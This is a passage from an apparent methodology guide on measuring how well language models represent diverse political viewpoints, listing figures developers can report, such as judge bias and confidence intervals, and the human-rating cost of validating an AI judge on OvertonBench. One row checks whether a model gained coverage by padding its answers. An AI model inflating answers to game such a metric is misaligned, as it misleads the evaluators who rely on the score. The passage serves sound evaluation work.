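| Who supplied the views, when, and how many people hold each one | Whether the list fits the intended users and whether single respondents count as viewpoints |
| Unweighted and weighted coverage, by topic | Whether the model represents many small groups or a few large ones |
| The exact question put to people and to the judge | Whether "covered" means that an answer mentions a view or that its holders feel represented |
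| Each group's average rating, and coverage at cutoffs above and below the chosen one | Whether a slightly harsher or more lenient judge would change the result |
| The judge's version and the information it saw | Whether the method would work on a new question |
| A comparison in which the judge scores every model | Whether the judge can rank models without human ratings |
| The judge's average signed error for each party and each model | Whether it favours one side or overrates a particular model |
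| Precision and answer length | Whether the model gained coverage by padding its answers |
| Confidence intervals for differences between models | Whether the ranking could be due to chance |

OvertonBench already provides several of these, including both versions of the score, the cutoff, confidence intervals and the full results for each political question. Anyone can use them to recalculate the judge's ranking.

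A developer can produce most of the other figures from data it already has. Checking the judge costs more because people must rate answers from every model in the comparison. Each question in OvertonBench had about 60 raters, so adding one model to the comparison would take about 900 more ratings across the 15 political questions. A developer that can't pay for these ratings can publish the judge's scores to help choose which models to study further, but it shouldn't present them as a measure of how well the public feels represented.
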